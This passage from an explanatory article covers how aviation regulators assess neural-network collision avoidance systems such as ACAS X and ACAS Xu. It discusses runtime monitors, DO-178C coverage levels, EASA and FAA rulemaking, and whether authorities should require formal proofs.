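A monitor for the give-way rule has the same blind spot, and the fallback in *Staying on Spec* always turns right. Checking the model's assumptions, as Mitsch and Platzer propose, might not help either, because the ship could move exactly as predicted until it ran aground. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) says the monitoring architecture ensures that any surprises left in a learned component don't affect safety, but this is true only of surprises that the monitor can detect and the fallback can handle.

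Narrowing the operating conditions works best here. If the operator lets the policy steer only on the open sea, the ship stays away from sandbanks even though nobody has decided what it should do near one. But the limit has to concern the relevant facts. Ranges for speed and distance, like those for ACAS Xu, would not exclude sandbanks or high ground.

Some unforeseen situations also arise within any useful set of operating limits. For example, police can hold back traffic on any street where a driverless car is allowed to drive.

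## What evidence do aviation authorities accept?

A manufacturer has to convince an aviation authority that a new avoidance system is safe enough before airliners can carry it. The authority is the FAA in the US and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in most of Europe. Both have accepted ACAS X, which uses lookup tables, but neither has finished its rules for neural networks.

### Requirements, tests and coverage

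Both authorities use the same standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. Engineers write down what the system must do and break this into smaller requirements until a programmer can turn each one into code. They then link every piece of code to the requirement it serves, and test every requirement. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that they also check what the software does when equipment fails, inputs are invalid or sensor data is poor.

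For example, one requirement might be to suppress an advisory if it is "descend" and the aircraft is below 1,100 feet. A programmer can write this as a single "if" statement, and three tests cover it:

| Test | Below 1,100 ft? | Advisory is "descend"? | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Suppress it |
| 2 | No | Yes | Keep it |
| 3 | Yes | No | Keep it |

Engineers also measure coverage, which is how much of the code the tests have exercised. If some code never runs in any test, either a test is missing or the code does something nobody asked for. The coverage they need depends on how much harm a failure could do:

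| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Each condition changes the outcome on its own |
| B | Hazardous | Every decision goes both ways |
| C | Major | Every statement runs |
| D | Minor | No set coverage |
| E | No effect on safety | The standard sets no objectives |

At level C, test 1 is enough for the "if" statement. Level B also needs test 2, and level A needs all three.

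### Why a table fits this process better

The code that reads an ACAS X table is ordinary software, and engineers can trace and test each step. The numbers in the table are data, and each must match the value in the published standard. A manufacturer can therefore check its copy entry by entry.

That check shows only that the aircraft carries the right table. An exact copy of run 13 would have passed it, even though run 13 contained bad advice. The authorities therefore need separate evidence that the table gives good advice.

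A network is also a short program with a long list of numbers, and a manufacturer could check a copy of its weights in the same way. But each table entry is the expected cost of one action in one situation, so engineers can recalculate or correct it without changing the advice elsewhere. A single weight affects the advice in many situations and has no comparable meaning. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) describes this as a break in the chain of requirements, because engineers can't derive the weights from what the system is supposed to do.

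Engineers learn almost nothing about a neural network from code coverage, because the program does the same multiplications and additions for every input. It branches only on whether a unit's value is below zero, and a single run normally takes both branches because some units are active and others aren't. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test can give 100% coverage, although it tries only one combination of active and inactive units.

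### The evidence for ACAS X

Two standards bodies, RTCA in the US and EUROCAE in Europe, publish the ACAS X designs. The main evidence for them comes from simulating millions of encounters between aircraft using ACAS X, TCAS or no system. Flight tests checked that the logic also worked with real aircraft and sensors. The FAA flew an early version in 2013, and in 2014 NASA and the FAA tested a version for uncrewed aircraft on a large drone. Such tests include far too few encounters to measure a collision rate.

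Independent teams, including those of Jeannin and Lee, also found faults in development versions while the designers could still make changes. Formal methods therefore contributed to the review of ACAS X. But its acceptance, like that of TCAS, rests on the argument that it prevents far more collisions than it causes, rather than on a proof that every advisory is safe.

FlightGlobal reports that US and European regulators have both acted to permit ACAS X in commercial airspace. That doesn't mean every version is ready for use:

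| Version | Standard published | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Xa, for airliners | 2018 | Permitted as an alternative to TCAS |
| Xo, extra functions for Xa | 2018 | FAA guidance covers its use on parallel approaches |
| Xu, for uncrewed aircraft | 2020 | The standard alone doesn't permit an aircraft to fly |
| Xr, for helicopters | No | Still a draft in the NTSB's 2026 report |

### Where the rules for machine learning stand

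EASA is writing general rules first. Until they are ready, it is using concept papers to tell applicants what evidence to prepare. It published the second issue in March 2024. The proposed third issue, released in June 2026, also covers reinforcement learning and operations with no human present (EASA, 2026).

The rules themselves are less advanced. In November 2025, EASA proposed a set of specifications, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to each area of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). By September 2026, comments on the first proposal had closed, but EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). The AI Act leaves most requirements for civil aviation to aviation law (Mondaq, 2026, *EU AI Act News*).

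FAA regulations already require a system to do its job and keep the effects of failures acceptable. The FAA expects these rules to be adequate for networks that stop learning before they enter service, but the industry lacks an agreed way to show that a network complies. For now, the FAA works this out with each applicant and records the result in an "issue paper". The roadmap scheduled the first general position papers for early 2026.

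SAE International, a US-based engineering body, and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. Their 2025 committee slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, give June 2026 as the publication target and report about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

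The first issue will cover only supervised learning, in which the training data includes the right answers. This includes a network that imitates an ACAS X table, because the table supplies the answers, but excludes a policy trained by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning. EUROCAE's analysis of what reinforcement learning would need isn't due until mid-2027.

The standard also stops at level C, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially refuse networks at levels A and B. This is a bigger obstacle for collision avoidance, because a network that could steer an airliner into another aircraft would probably belong in level A or B, and then even a finished standard wouldn't provide a route to approval.

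### Operating conditions and unintended behaviour

In a September 2026 summary for other aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants what a system should not be used for, and whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases. This table compares its approach with the other two:

| | Operating conditions | Unintended behaviour | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA | Applicants declare the limits and test within them | Applicants show robustness, estimate performance on new inputs and monitor the system in service | A possible form of evidence |
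| FAA | Data must cover all valid inputs | Stress tests, with research on the kinds of behaviour to expect | A research topic |
| SAE and EUROCAE draft | Engineers set requirements for performance and data | A controlled process limits errors and their effects | The committee's slides name no method |

None of them requires a proof. EASA's objectives also leave much of the method open. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a whole system's operation into operating limits for the network inside it.

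The FAA's definition of "unintended behaviour" could exclude advice that leads to collisions. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA calls a network's output intended if the input is within the declared operating conditions, and unintended if it is outside them. Bak and Tran found collisions at speeds within the range used to train the ACAS Xu networks, so the advice that led to them would count as intended. The FAA would have to catch that advice as an error instead, but its measure of expected error is statistical, so a rare failure could have little effect on the average.

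EASA's approach has a similar weakness. The agency asks applicants for a limit on how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than on its training data, but this limit also applies to average performance. Testing edge cases separately helps, but only for the cases someone has identified.

The FAA reasonably objects that the joint standard focuses on how engineers develop a network, with too little on testing the finished one. Careful data management makes mistakes less likely, but it can't show whether a particular network will turn an aircraft the right way.

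### Has either authority approved a neural avoidance system?

As far as public documents show, neither authority has approved a neural network that chooses avoidance manoeuvres. The risk models in ACAS X are tables calculated from an MDP, so their approval sets no precedent for trained weights, even though the FAA's roadmap describes the models as "developed through machine learning".

The closest case is a small Collins Aerospace network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing a slower calculation much as the ACAS Xu networks replace a table. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its training data, its operating conditions and its test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper setting out how such evidence could show compliance. Part of this account comes from Cofer, who works at Collins, the applicant. The network is at level D, and the pilot can safely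 ignore a poor recommendation. Approving the method also does not approve a product for use in flight.

Another company, Daedalean, developed a network that finds other aircraft in camera images and helps pilots of small aircraft see them. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the company expected approval by early 2025. Even if approved, the system would only detect traffic, and the pilot would still decide how to avoid it.

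A US government report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), names collision avoidance as a promising use of machine learning. It concludes that assurance and certification methods must improve significantly before such systems can be used for safety-critical work.

### Should authorities require proof?

Some engineers think authorities should judge a network by what it does. In a panel discussion reported in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, an engineer from Collins argued for verifying a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, regardless of how it works internally. ACAS X supports this view, because regulators accepted its table without a proof that every entry was safe. Requiring such a proof for a network that copies the table would hold the network to a stricter standard than the table itself.

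Proofs can also cover the wrong situations. Katz and colleagues' proofs about an intruder directly ahead, for example, apply only when it is too late to prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC). An authority that asked only for "a proof" might receive one like this. Simulation can also cover the complete system, which most proofs don't.

The case for proof starts with how rare failures have to be. For a hazardous failure, the usual limit on airliners is one in ten million flight hours. Showing this by flight testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 30 million hours without such a failure:

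$$\frac{3}{10^{-7}} = 3\times10^{7}\ \text{hours}$$

One aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 3,400 years. Simulation is much faster, but its results depend on the encounter model. For conventional software, the authorities address this problem by relying on requirements, traceability and coverage as well as testing. Much of that support is unavailable for a neural network, so other evidence is needed in its place.

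Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers a "black box" unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how it reaches its decisions. A proof that a network always obeys a rule wouldn't meet this objection, because it need not explain how the network works.

Verifiers are now so fast on small networks like those for ACAS Xu that running time is no longer a good reason to avoid proof. An authority could reasonably require proof of specific rules, preferably ones derived from the aircraft's motion, and still require simulation of the complete system. This would not work for a network like Daedalean's, because nobody can write an exact formula for which camera images contain an aircraft. Without a complete rule to prove, most of the evidence would have to come from testing.
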